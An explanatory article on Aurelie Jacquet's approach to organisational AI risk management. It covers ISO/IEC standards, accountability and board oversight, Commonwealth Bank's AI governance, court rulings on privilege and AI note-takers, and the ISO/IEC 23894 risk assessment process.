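# Aurelie Jacquet on AI risk management and organisational accountability for AI

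## Who Aurelie Jacquet is and why they say an AI policy is not enough

Aurelie Jacquet advises companies and governments on managing the risks of artificial intelligence, and chairs the committee that represents Australia in writing international AI standards. Jacquet previously worked in litigation and international arbitration, on privacy at a large organisation, and in compliance for algorithmic traders, who let software place their orders. They now run a consultancy, Ethical AI Consulting, whose clients include Fortune 500 and ASX 20 companies, according to the podcast Technology and Security.

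Jacquet also serves as an AI expert for the OECD, an intergovernmental body that issues policy guidance to its mostly wealthy members, and sits on the New South Wales government's AI Assessment Committee. *Think tank to help Australian business scale AI* (Trend, 2022) lists other posts from that period, including research consulting for Australia's national science agency and expert work for the European Commission. Jacquet co-chaired an AI certification programme linked to the World Economic Forum and, according to a short 6GWorld biography, worked on an ethics certification scheme run by the engineers' association IEEE.

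There is little public record of Jacquet's views, mainly two interviews from 2026 and a set of slides from 2024. One interview is the podcast hosted by Miah Hammond-Errey, which has a full transcript that is garbled in places. The other is a written piece, *The moment “responsible AI” becomes real* (Hamer, 2026), which mixes short quotations from Jacquet with much longer paraphrases. Several of its neatest lines are Hamer's own. The slides, *Implementing GenAI responsibly* (2024), are mostly headings and lists of standards. Jacquet therefore comes across as a practitioner in conversation, giving plenty of examples but few detailed replies to critics.

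### The argument against stopping at a policy

At the end of the podcast, Hammond-Errey asked what the conversation had missed. Jacquet said that an AI policy is "the first step, but it's not the last step", and that an organisation should not scale AI until it has turned its policy into controls. A control is a concrete measure that reduces a risk, such as a test before release, an access limit or an alarm, and Jacquet wants controls at every stage of a system's life. Software that automates a task repeats its mistakes along with the task, so a company that rolls a system out widely before it has controls spreads the failures as well as the benefits.

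Jacquet told Hamer more bluntly that high-level policy and strategy can be "very nice", but if an organisation cannot tailor them to the use case, "they're not worth the piece of paper they've been written on". A use case is a specific job for an AI system, done for particular people with particular data. A bank's commitment to fairness, for example, does not specify which groups of applicants the team building a loan model should compare, how large a difference in refusals the bank will tolerate, or who may stop the launch. Somebody has to settle those points for that model before the policy can have any effect on it.

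Tailoring to the use case is the second of three principles Jacquet gave Hamer. The first is to build on existing practices: "You do not reinvent the wheel for AI." In Hamer's paraphrase, the processes that already govern a service should also cover the AI that powers it, because a separate regime forces teams to translate between two sets of rules, and they will bypass one of them when a deadline arrives. The third principle is that governance practices have to fit how builders work. Jacquet recalled teams asking in 2018, "How do you do fairness?" By Hamer's account, the useful answer was to work out at the start of the project what fairness meant for that team, since adding it later is expensive and sometimes impossible.

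Jacquet's dislike of reinvention extends to vocabulary. Asked on Technology and Security why the field keeps renaming itself, Jacquet said that "ethical AI" came first and was about aspirations, expressed as goals and principles. "Responsible AI" followed once incidents began to appear. Nobody wanted to regulate the technology, so organisations received general guidance and were told to behave responsibly. The current term is "safe AI", because these systems are now part of daily life. Jacquet thinks the work itself has changed much less than the names, and says they were already looking at bias, reliability and intellectual-property incidents in 2018. In practice the three ideas overlap. No organisation has a complete data set, so a team dealing with bias first makes sure that the gaps in its data hurt nobody. It then improves the data, going beyond what the law requires where it can, until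 results are as equal as it can make them.

### How wide the gap is

The best figures comparing principle with practice come from the Australian Responsible AI Index, a survey by the research firm Fifth Quadrant. Gradient Institute's *New guidance to help businesses implement Responsible AI* reported that, in an earlier edition, 82% of businesses believed they practised responsible AI, while fewer than 24% had concrete measures in place. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), sponsored by the federal government, surveyed 418 people who decide on AI strategy at organisations that have at least 20 staff and are using or introducing AI. It asked about 45 practices. The average score was 43 out of 100, one point lower than in 2024, and 12% of organisations reached the top band, which starts at 70. The scoring is generous, since a practice that an organisation only plans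 to adopt earns half the points of one it has adopted.

Across the whole sample, 94% of organisations had some AI standard or guideline in place. In the lowest band, 81% did, yet organisations in that band had implemented, on average, only four or five of the 45 practices. These figures show the gap Jacquet criticises between having an AI policy and putting it into practice.

The survey's gap between confidence and practice on human oversight is better measured as 21 points, though, which is still large, than as the 35 Fifth Quadrant reports. Fifth Quadrant compares the 58% of respondents who were highly confident that people could control their systems or intervene with the 23% who had adopted specific oversight measures for systems that learn or act autonomously. But 37% had mechanisms for human intervention in critical decisions, which is closer to what the confidence question covered.

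A newer, smaller data set shows the same pattern. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* covers nearly 250 organisations that filled in an online self-assessment. About 45% had a risk or governance committee, but only 20% had robust processes for detecting drift (a model's performance worsening over time) and other unintended effects in a live system, and 17% had oversight suited to autonomous systems. Their average score was 44, close to the survey's 43, which the firm takes as a sign that both figures describe the country fairly. But the self-assessed scores were more spread out, with 31% of organisations in the lowest band and 21% in the highest, against 17% and 12% in the survey. Organisations that volunteer for a self-assessment are not a random sample, so the similar averages may be partly luck.

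Both data sets also rely on what managers report about their own employers, whereas regulators can ask for the paperwork. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which polices conduct in financial services, did so for *Beware the gap* (2024), its review of 23 financial firms and the 624 AI use cases they had running or in development in December 2023. Twelve of the firms had written at least some of Australia's eight AI ethics principles into their policies, but in some of those cases ASIC could not tell how staff should apply them.

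The review's case studies are more informative than its counts. One firm had introduced a requirement to consider telling customers about AI, but had never applied it to a model it was already using for insurance claims. "It wasn't in our process then; it is now," the firm explained. Another firm's policy required every model to be listed in a central register, but it discovered while answering ASIC's questions that some were missing. A third had no AI policy at all. It used a model to predict which borrowers would default, and about ten months after launch an internal report found poor documentation, no monitoring process and no way to explain the scores. The firm kept using the model for several more months before replacing it. That case supports the other half of Jacquet's sentence, that a policy is still the first step. It was also unusual, because ASIC judged that governance clearly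 lagged AI use at only two of the 23 firms, both relatively small.

More recently, in late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined a group of the largest banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) funds it supervises. APRA (2026) told the industry in an April letter that most entities accepted that existing prudential rules cover AI, yet "few have operationalised governance in practice". Many firms relied on policy directions or after-the-fact detection to deal with staff using AI tools outside the approved framework, but APRA wanted technical controls. Such a control would block a public chatbot's site, for example, rather than rely on an instruction to staff not to paste customer records into it. APRA gives no figure for "few", so the letter doesn't show how much has changed since 2023. But APRA's complaint is nearly the same as Jacquet's, and it concerns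 large, closely supervised firms. ASIC sent a similar open letter on 8 May 2026, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore's note *APRA's call to action on AI governance*.

APRA's letter is harder to reconcile with the first of Jacquet's three principles. In it, APRA criticises a tendency to treat AI risk as "just another technology", and blames that habit for weak monitoring, weak change management and poor handling of systems at the end of their life. ASIC had seen something similar two years earlier, when the least mature firms relied entirely on their existing frameworks and carried every weakness of those frameworks over into AI. Jacquet does recommend "uplifting existing practice". Their example is security, where teams that once protected only the data now have to protect the model too. But on the podcast they called the move from one generation of AI to the next "a small adaptation",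 which looks optimistic for assurance, at least. APRA found firms checking AI with one-off, sample-based tests, which suit systems that stay the same, and few had the continuous monitoring that would catch a model getting worse.

### What the standards are for

Jacquet's main answer to the gap is international standards. Jacquet's slides reduce the case to a formula: a robust, repeatable process that is recognised internationally lets an organisation scale AI responsibly. The standards come from a joint committee of two bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee had published 39 AI standards by October 2025 and had 45 more in development, according to Standards Australia (2025). Four of them matter most for governing an organisation's use of AI:

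- ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, checks and corrections through which an organisation runs its AI. It is the only one of the four against which an organisation can obtain a certificate. Standards Australia (2024) adopted it as a national standard that February.
- ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on managing AI risk, and adapts the general risk standard ISO 31000.
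- ISO/IEC 38507 is for boards and other governing bodies, and covers what an organisation's use of AI means for their duties.
- ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessment, a documented study of how a system may affect people and society.

Certification appeals to Jacquet because it gives people good grounds for trusting an AI system. They said on Technology and Security that everyone trusts differently, so an organisation can't manage trust itself, which they called "impossible to manage", but it can give people reasons to trust. Jacquet calls this justified trust and credits British work for the idea. An independent body confirms that the right controls are in place, and people then decide for themselves whether to use the system. IT Brief Australia similarly describes ISO/IEC 42001 certification as independent evidence of auditable processes, where a company would otherwise have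 only its internal policies to show.

Jacquet speaks of certifying that an AI system has the right controls, but a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system around it. A hospital buying a triage tool from a certified supplier learns that the supplier has a process for testing its products, but not whether this tool sorts patients correctly.

Jacquet expects buyers to drive the uptake of ISO/IEC 42001, as they did with the information security standard ISO 27001. Most people don't know ISO 27001, but corporate buyers routinely ask suppliers whether they comply with it, which gives suppliers a reason to do so. Jacquet wants ISO/IEC 42001 to play the same part in AI procurement. It would also help firms that sell across borders. Singapore has adopted the standard too, and although its regulation differs from Australia's, Jacquet says the two countries now agree on the key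 controls.

Insurance is the more speculative incentive. Jacquet said that insurers had not so far offered cover specific to AI, but that some had begun to study which frameworks help to manage the risk. She said that if insurers start offering such cover, organisations with good practices could find it easier to get.

Hamer raised the problem of compliance theatre with Jacquet, the worry that a certificate becomes one more piece of paper. The reply, mostly in Hamer's paraphrase, was that standards are valuable when they set baseline controls, "the must do", without prescribing every step, so that each organisation can build them into its own way of working. This answers the complaint that standards are rigid, but it does much less to answer the complaint that they are hollow, because organisations free to choose their own steps can still do very little.

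The 2025 Index gives some indication of how often that happens. In the survey, 36% of organisations said they had the ISO management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in place, but only 25% had clearly designated roles for the responsible use of AI, which the standard requires. Even if every organisation with designated roles also used the standard, at least 11% of the sample, or nearly a third of those claiming the standard, lacked those roles. The survey did not record who held a certificate, but an auditor should catch such a basic omission, so the figures support certification over self-declaration. However, audits are periodic and rely on samples, limits that APRA also criticised in firms' own assurance, so a certified organisation still has to monitor its systems between audits.

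Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards against which their own AI systems are measured. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft were among the sponsors of the ISO/IEC committee's October 2025 meeting in Australia. Sponsorship does not show that they drafted the standards, and Standards Australia quotes Jacquet saying that Australian experts have worked on the texts with 49 other countries since 2017. Jacquet also has a stake in the outcome, because they help write the standards and are paid to advise companies on responsible AI. Their case for certification therefore needs support from people who do neither. APRA, which has no commercial interest in the matter, supports part of that case. It expects firms to use "globally recognised control frameworks", but does not ask them to get a certificate.

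## Deciding who answers for an AI system

Jacquet distinguishes accountability from oversight and says people often confuse them. Whoever is accountable for an AI system must answer for its results, including its failures. Oversight means monitoring the system or the people who run it. Jacquet told Hamer that "oversight helps for accountability", but that "even if it goes wrong, there'll be an organisation accountable for it". A company that adds a review panel for its AI has more oversight, but may still have nobody who has to explain a failure to the customer.

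Jacquet would usually leave accountability with the business unit that uses the AI system to deliver a service. In Hamer's paraphrase, moving accountability elsewhere makes the system harder to manage because the accountable party no longer understands the service. For example, if a model ranks insurance claims by urgency, the claims department knows which delays hurt customers most and what its staff do when a ranking looks wrong. A central AI office may know the model better, but it sees little of this and can't change how the claims staff work.

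AI makes the owner's job harder because the risks depend on one another. For example, privacy depends on security, and security depends on how staff handle data. Jacquet concludes, again in paraphrase, that the specialists in each risk have to work more closely together and that somebody needs the authority to trade one risk off against another.

### Risk appetite and the right to decide

The owner also needs to know which risks the organisation will take and which it won't. Jacquet therefore wants the organisation to define this as its risk appetite. Jacquet's example is emotion recognition, software that infers feelings from faces or voices. Some organisations banned it altogether during earlier waves of AI because they judged it too inaccurate. A team in one of those organisations would know not to spend six months building a tool that reads job candidates' faces, because a committee would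 refuse it.

On Technology and Security, Jacquet went further and called emotion recognition "a terrible use of AI", since people express emotion too differently for software to find a pattern. They added that many countries had more or less banned it. That overstates the best-known ban, in the European Union's AI Act, which covers only workplaces and education and exempts medical and safety uses. Inaccuracy is also not the only reason to refuse the technology. A call centre could object to software that tracks its workers' moods all day even if the software were always right. If its risk appetite mentions only accuracy, the call centre will have to argue the question again whenever a supplier produces a better test score.

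Someone must then have the authority to approve or reject a proposal. Jacquet told Hamer that organisations without clear governance structures get stuck in "committee lock", where a proposal goes from the privacy committee to the security committee to the risk committee and back again. Suppose a hospital wants software that writes up consultations. The privacy committee wants the recordings to stay on the hospital's own servers. The security committee thinks those servers are too old and prefers the supplier's cloud, so the proposal goes back to privacy. Both committees are doing their jobs, but neither has the authority to decide which of the two risks the hospital should take. Hamer adds that delay is also harmful because teams that can't get approval start experimenting out of sight.

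Jacquet doesn't offer a test for committee lock, but an organisation could look for signs of it in its records. The clearest sign is a proposal that returns to a committee that has already reviewed it, with no new evidence and no change to the design. Another is a project lead who can't name the person able to approve the project. Delay alone is weak evidence of committee lock. A committee that sends a proposal back for a missing bias test has told the team what to do next, whereas a team in committee lock can satisfy every committee and still get no answer.

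### What Jacquet asks of boards

Jacquet first reassures directors that they know their business better than anyone, so they can already judge which uses of AI make sense. They still need to learn the basics of the technology, as they once did with laptops. Jacquet also wants them to have a "litigation mind". As a litigator, Jacquet had to learn aviation rules for one case and the construction of a tower for another, quickly enough to question the experts. Directors can do the same with AI. For example, a director asked to approve a claims model might ask what happens to a customer when the model is wrong, and who would find out first.

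Jacquet also suggests having one board member who follows AI closely, because so much is said about AI that directors struggle to tell which sources to trust. The other directors may then leave the subject to that person. Jacquet insists that the whole board ask questions, which guards against this only if the chair holds directors to it.

Jacquet wants organisations to train their second line before they scale AI. These are the risk and compliance staff below the board who check the business units and set rules for them. If they don't understand how to manage the risk, Jacquet said, "good luck scaling it". Jacquet asked listeners to imagine a bank or health company selling its usual products with a second line that had never learned about those products.

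Executives should also keep a map of how their AI systems depend on each other and on people. If a fraud model sends its scores to a system that freezes cards, retraining the model will change how the card system behaves. The card system's owner needs to know about the retraining beforehand, but may not know the fraud team.

### AI notes and legal privilege

Jacquet's most specific advice to directors concerns AI note-takers. A board's discussions with its lawyers are normally privileged, so an opponent in court can't demand to see them. Jacquet warned that a board which feeds such a discussion into an AI system will probably lose that protection, "if we were to follow the US decision". Jacquet mentioned "a couple" of US cases but named none.

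The most relevant case is the fraud prosecution of Bradley Heppner, a finance executive. Once he knew he was a target, Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read them. The federal judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Heppner had used it without his lawyers' direction, and that the chats were not confidential because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties. The part of the ruling closest to Jacquet's point is a footnote, where the judge wrote that even if Heppner had typed in privileged advice, he gave up the privilege "just as if he had shared it with any other third party".

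The ruling is narrower than Jacquet's summary of it. Rakoff left open whether Claude might count as a lawyer's agent if counsel had told Heppner to use it. The finding on confidentiality also relied on one privacy policy, and a company can negotiate a contract that bars its supplier from training on or disclosing its data. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) criticises commentary that treats any use of AI as an automatic waiver.

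Other courts have since protected litigants' AI material. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, count four such civil rulings by June, from Michigan, Colorado, Texas and New York. These rulings don't refute Jacquet, because they concern work product, which is material a party prepares for litigation. A party usually loses work-product protection only by showing the material to an opponent or making it much more likely that the opponent will see it. Privilege is easier to lose, since telling an outsider can be enough. Three of the four cases also involved people representing themselves. The law firm Skadden (2026) points out that work-product protection may not cover ordinary minute-taking, even when a board is discussing a lawsuit, so the rulings would give a board limited help.

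None of these cases involved an AI note-taker in a boardroom. Courts had not squarely decided whether using one waives privilege, according to a June memorandum by the law firm Cahill, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Discusses A.I. Note Takers in Corporate Meetings* (2026). US rulings also do not bind Australian courts. The question remains open, so Jacquet's advice is a sensible precaution.

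Later cases give boards a reason besides privilege to be careful with AI transcripts. Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) describes a dispute, heard by a Delaware court in August 2026, over a board's refusal to let an investor nominate rival directors. The court had both the official minutes and AI transcripts of the same meetings. The minutes recorded that the board had adopted a defensive measure to protect shareholders, but in the transcript the chairman described it as "necessary in order for the board to remain in its position". The investor won, and although the transcripts did not decide the case, the court cited them when it assessed the board's motives.

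The supplier's use of the recordings also matters. A US court treated the note-taking company Otter.ai as a third-party eavesdropper because it had used customers' conversations for its own commercial purposes. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) recommends restricting transcription in sensitive discussions and considering having a lawyer take the notes when legal advice is given. A board following this advice would switch off the AI note-taker before its lawyer speaks.

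Switching off a recorder won't be enough once AI agents can open files by themselves. On 2 December 2026 a Kansas magistrate judge ruled against Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb is suing over a trademark. Tillman had given an OpenAI coding agent access to a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files without first certifying the safeguards that a court order required. According to Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, Tillman unsuccessfully argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. The case concerned a protective order rather than privilege, but a company secretary who gives an agent access to the board's papers could face a similar argument.

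### Commonwealth Bank's committees

Jacquet's main Australian example of good practice is Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest bank. They praised its report, *Our Approach to Adopting AI*, for showing other organisations what doing AI well involves. Their praise is not independent, since they also said they had helped with the report. The bank does not name them in it. In a passage about industry forums, it writes that it "collaborated with the Chair of Australia's AI standards committee", which is Jacquet's post, but it doesn't describe the work. In *CommBank releases Australian-first report outlining how it is adopting AI* (2026), the bank identifies an executive, Alex Matthews, as the lead on the report. The claim that Jacquet helped with the report itself therefore rests on their own account.

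The bank divides responsibility for AI among several layers:

- The board has ultimate responsibility for how the bank governs risk. It sets a risk appetite for AI every year, as it does for lending and liquidity, according to iTnews' *CBA sets up dedicated AI risk committee for governance*.
- The chief executive and the executive leadership team answer to the board for managing AI's risks and opportunities.
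- The AI Risk Committee sits below the executives. It oversees the bank's framework for AI risk and gives "challenge and advice" on higher-risk use cases. A separate Model Risk Governance Committee supports the approval of models.
- Committees in each business unit manage risk in their own areas and may review AI models.

Some of these arrangements should help prevent committee lock. The AI Risk Committee's stated role is to challenge and advise, so it shouldn't add another veto. An authorised individual must approve each model before launch, and the bank's principles call for a named employee to be accountable for each system. The bank does not say whether that employee must work in the business unit, as Jacquet would prefer. It has also worked to strengthen the second line, with more than 8,700 participants in a course on AI risk since November 2024, though attendance doesn't show how well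 they can now challenge a model.

A higher-risk chatbot could still face a long series of checks. It might need extra reviews by specialists and senior leaders, a privacy assessment, an independent model review and security testing, and it might also go before two or three committees. The bank doesn't explain who decides when two reviewers disagree, and it publishes no approval times or numbers of refusals. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the structure avoids committee lock, though it has the right parts to do so. The report also leaves out employees' own use of AI and the assistants they build for internal use, which is where workarounds would appear if official approval were too slow.

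The bank's best-known AI mistake was its decision, announced in July 2025, to cut 45 customer service roles, about 0.1% of its Australian workforce, after introducing a voice bot to handle calls. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, the Finance Sector Union said that call volumes were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. These claims could both be true if demand grew by more than the 2,000 calls the bot took. The bank could tell whether it still needed the 45 people only by looking at the overall workload.

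The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts. It conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), and offered staff the choice of staying or leaving with a payout. A spokesman quoted in Cyber Daily's *CBA announces ‘Australia-first’ AI plan, but has it learnt from its mistakes?* (2026) said the original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank apologised and says it has reviewed its processes.

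The bank had set up its AI governance forum in 2024, before the cuts. It has not said which unit or committee approved them, so the case doesn't prove that the forum failed. But the model checks the bank describes cover matters such as accuracy, bias and security, and a voice bot could pass them all even if managers misjudged how many staff they still needed. People outside the governance structure forced the correction. In its report, the bank promises to consult employees when AI changes their roles, but doesn't mention the voice bot in that passage.

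### When the owner is a poor judge

The voice-bot case also exposes a weakness in Jacquet's rule that the business should be accountable. A unit that expects savings from a system has a reason to believe favourable figures, and the harm often falls on others, such as the staff it lays off or the customers it turns away. The rule makes the unit answer for that harm afterwards, but it doesn't make the unit's forecast any less biased.

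Jacquet's other advice partly addresses this problem. The board sets limits that the unit can't change, and a trained second line checks the unit's claims. That works only if the second line can stop a launch and checks the promised benefits as well as the model. Commonwealth Bank requires a reviewer who is independent of the model's developer, but that reviewer could still report to the manager who wants the savings. With both safeguards in place, the rule is better than having a central AI office own every system. Such an office would have less to gain from each system, but it would also know less about the damage.

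Suppliers create a different problem, because a business unit that builds a service on another company's model usually can't inspect the training data or prevent an update. The unit can still answer for the decision to use the model, since it can test the model on its own cases before launch and refuse a supplier that won't give notice of changes. Commonwealth Bank checks suppliers when it takes them on and has processes for reassessing them when a service changes materially. But a single unit has little bargaining power over a large AI company, and if ten units use the same model, one update affects them all. It would make more sense for the executive who signs the contract to answer for the shared model, and for each unit to answer for how it uses the model. Jacquet's dependency map would show where that split is necessary.

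### Overseers who are being nudged

All these arrangements rely on people being able to judge an AI system for themselves, and Jacquet doubts that they always can. When asked on Technology and Security which strategic risk governments underrate most, Jacquet answered "nudging and oversight". A nudge steers someone's choice without forbidding the alternatives. Jacquet's example was charities that track their more generous donors and show them higher suggested amounts without telling them why. Jacquet then asked how anyone gets "good oversight from people and accountability when they're being nudged every day".

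One problem is that people trust machines too readily, a tendency Jacquet traces to Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. Newer systems are also much better at using language, which is how people persuade each other. Jacquet imagined a legal case that an AI system gives a 1% chance of winning. Once everyone has seen that number, who would take the case? A lawyer could still disagree, but would have to start by arguing against the figure.

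The same thing could happen to the named approver at a bank. If an AI tool drafts the risk assessment and recommends approval, the approver remains accountable but may add very little oversight. Jacquet called human oversight "a bit fraught" and said organisations need to be careful where they put it, because a person can't watch everything. Jacquet pointed to international work on assessing how reliable the human and the interaction are, as well as the AI's answer, but said it was only beginning and that there was "no perfect answer yet".

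For now, Jacquet's main remedy is giving people time to think and to challenge what the system produces. This is in tension with Jacquet's advice to executives that an organisation can't keep its processes as they are when its models change quickly. Jacquet acknowledged both needs but didn't say how to balance them. A bank could start by sending its approvers fewer cases and asking them to write down their own view before they open the AI's recommendation.

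## Assessing a proposed use of AI before approval

Jacquet thinks many AI projects fail because the organisation chose the wrong job for the system. On Technology and Security, Jacquet gave three questions to ask about any proposed use. What does the law require of the product or service? Does the organisation have the right data, or can it improve or acquire it? Do people need the service, and does it fit the way they work?

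Suppose a lender wants an AI assistant to answer customers who are struggling to make their repayments. In Australia a borrower can ask for hardship help orally or in writing, and the lender must then respond by a legal deadline. An assistant that answers "I've lost my job" with sympathy and a link, but never passes the request on, could put the lender in breach. The lender also needs past enquiries with correct answers, from the full range of its customers, and has to find out whether people in financial trouble will type their problems into a chat window.

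Jacquet emphasises the legal question most. They said that about three quarters of the AI incidents they see happen because an organisation didn't understand the requirements of its product or service. Jacquet didn't give a source for the figure or say which incidents they were counting, so it is best read as a consultant's impression. They also didn't make clear whether "requirement" meant only legal duties or everything the product had to do.

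Jacquet illustrated the question of need with hospitals, which keep receiving new systems that staff don't adopt because they are badly designed. They said AI works well where the data is stable and the process is clear, as in fraud detection or monitoring trains, and badly where there is no pattern. The lender's assistant falls in between, since the hardship rules are fixed but customers describe their troubles in many different ways. Jacquet advises organisations to start with what they know best, because they already know where the problems are.

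### Turning the questions into steps for builders

Jacquet says they worked with Amazon Web Services (AWS) on guidance that turns such questions into steps for the teams who build AI systems. AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (November 2025) has eight focus areas that follow a project through its life. The use case comes first because, according to AWS's *Define your specific problem*, a narrower use case lets a team assess risks and measure performance more precisely. A team can properly test an assistant that answers home-loan customers' questions about hardship applications, but "an assistant for customers" is too broad for that.

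AWS's *RAIUC01-BP01 Clarify the business problem* offers a template for the problem statement, with blanks for the user, task, input, context, frequency and benefit. The lender might write that it wants to accurately answer about 10,000 typed questions a month, at any hour, from customers who are behind on a home loan, so that they can apply for help before missing another payment. The team should also collect figures on how often the problem occurs and what it would cost to do nothing.

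The next step is to check that the problem needs AI. A team that has already written "we need a chatbot" will find it hard to conclude that a clearer web page would do. The Digital Transformation Agency's *2. Purpose and expected benefits*, part of the Australian government's impact assessment tool, therefore has officials describe the problem first, without mentioning AI or any other solution.

The lens helps less with the law. AWS's *Use case* covers requirements and approvals last among its five topics, after the team has defined the problem, identified the people affected, refined the idea and studied how it changes their work. AWS's *Identify requirements and approvals* mostly refers the team to the organisation's own experts. AWS lets teams take the steps in any order, and a team that follows Jacquet would talk to those experts before working for weeks on a product that the law prohibits.

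AWS also warns against using the lens as a compliance checklist and calls its practices "considerations, not recommendations or requirements". In its terms of service, however, AWS requires customers who use its AI for consequential decisions, including those about access to credit, to evaluate the risks and put suitable testing and human oversight in place.

### The ISO/IEC 23894 process

Jacquet's 2024 slides list an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894, as the answer to which AI risks an organisation should consider and how it should manage them. The slides give only the standard's title, and no fuller commentary on it by Jacquet has been found. The method described below is therefore the standard's, and Jacquet may not agree with every part of it.

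The standard takes its broad definition of risk from the general standard ISO 31000, which counts both good and bad deviations from an organisation's objectives as risks. The lender would therefore assess both the chance that its assistant misleads people and the chance that it helps more of them than expected. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition of the standard, notes that other standards count only bad outcomes as risks and that this difference often causes confusion.

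An organisation begins by setting the scope, context and criteria. It lists where it develops or uses AI, and considers the laws, contracts and expectations that apply to each system. If an AI system would replace an existing one, the organisation can compare the two, including any risks the change would shift elsewhere. The criteria are used to decide which risks matter. A lender might decide, for example, that no group of customers should get more wrong answers than it gets now. It should settle this before it sees any test results, while nobody has a reason to relax the rule.

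The organisation also consults the people whom the system may affect, at this stage and throughout. According to the standard, there may be more of them than the organisation first expected. For the lender, they would include interpreters and the financial counsellors who help customers in debt.

Next comes risk identification, which Standards Australia's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), the identical Australian edition, divides into five parts:

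- Assets and their value. The lender's include its customer records and its customers' trust.
- Risk sources, meaning things that can give rise to a risk. One would be training data with few enquiries from people who speak limited English.
- Events and outcomes, such as the assistant misreading a request for help and treating it as a general question.
- Existing controls, such as a button that transfers the customer to a member of staff.
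- Consequences. The customer might miss the chance to pause repayments, and the lender might break the law.

Two annexes help with this work. One lists eleven objectives an organisation may want to protect: accountability, AI expertise, the availability and quality of training and test data, environmental impact, fairness, maintainability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and transparency and explainability. The other lists seven risk sources: a complex environment, a lack of transparency and explainability, the level of automation, machine learning itself, hardware problems, life-cycle problems, and technology that isn't ready.

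A team can use the two lists together by taking an objective and asking how each source could threaten it. Asking how machine learning could threaten fairness leads the team to the gap in the lender's training data. Asking how the level of automation could threaten accountability leads it to consider who is responsible for a hardship request that the assistant closes without a human seeing it.

Lists like these still depend on the imagination of whoever fills them in, and more active prompting may work better. In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that gives non-technical staff a checklist for each stage of development and AI-simulated personas of people who might be affected. The 18 practitioners in the study identified more harms, and more likely ones, with the tool than with ordinary worksheets. The study is small, but it suggests the lender should do more than circulate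 the annexes as a form.

In the analysis step, the organisation assesses how serious each consequence would be and how likely it is. It then evaluates the results against its criteria and decides which risks need treatment. Under ISO 31000, it can treat a risk by dropping the activity, removing the risk source, making the harm less likely or less severe, sharing the risk through a contract or insurance, or knowingly accepting it. The lender could collect more enquiries from customers with limited English, or have staff continue to handle those enquiries. It would then write a plan for carrying out its choice.

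The last parts of the ISO/IEC 23894 process are monitoring and review, and recording and reporting. A good record shows who accepted each risk and on what evidence, so the second line can challenge the decision and a later team can see why the lender made it. The standard is guidance, and the organisation still has to decide how many wrong answers to accept.

### Effects on people outside the organisation

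Because this process measures risk against the organisation's own objectives, it can miss harm to other people that doesn't affect those objectives. Suppose the lender's assistant wrongly tells a customer that they don't qualify for help, and the customer takes out an expensive payday loan to keep up their repayments. The lender gets its money on time and may never hear of the mistake, but the customer is much worse off.

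An impact assessment starts with that customer. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42005, applies to a system's foreseeable uses as well as its intended ones. Standards Australia adopted it unchanged that September as *Information technology* (2025). The standard also explains how to feed the findings into an organisation's wider risk management, where the lender could treat the payday loan as a risk even though its own accounts look healthy.

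The two kinds of assessment overlap, since fairness and privacy are already among the objectives in ISO/IEC 23894. But each organisation decides how much weight to give those objectives. Jacquet's slides put ISO/IEC 23894 under managing risk and ISO/IEC 42005 under ethics, where the question changes from "Can we do it?" to "Should we do it?"

The New South Wales government combines the two in its AI Assessment Framework, which appears in Jacquet's slides under its former name, the AI Assurance Framework. An agency answers questions about its proposed system, and the framework produces a risk level and a list of safeguards. NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services. The chatbot is rated high risk because it could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people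 receive. The agency must then complete a privacy impact assessment, cyber security and legal reviews and accessibility checks, and submit the chatbot to the AI Review Committee. That committee appears to be the AI Assessment Committee on which Jacquet sits. The framework doesn't cover the lender, a private company, but its assistant is similar enough to this chatbot that it would probably get the same rating.

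### Sorting hundreds of proposals

In Hamer's paraphrase, Jacquet said that organisations need triage because they will have hundreds of use cases. Triage means quickly sorting proposals first, so that risky ones get a full assessment and harmless ones go ahead without one.

The New South Wales framework shows how much time this can save. The old version put every system through the same assessment, which Digital NSW says could take 40 hours or more and needed a lot of expert help. At 40 hours each, 300 proposals would take 12,000 hours, or more than six people working full time for a year. Digital NSW says an agency can run the new version in about 15 minutes at the idea stage. The state's Office for AI put the time at under 30 minutes in iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. If an agency spent half an hour on each of the 300 proposals and picked out 30 for a 40-hour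 study, the total would be 1,350 hours.

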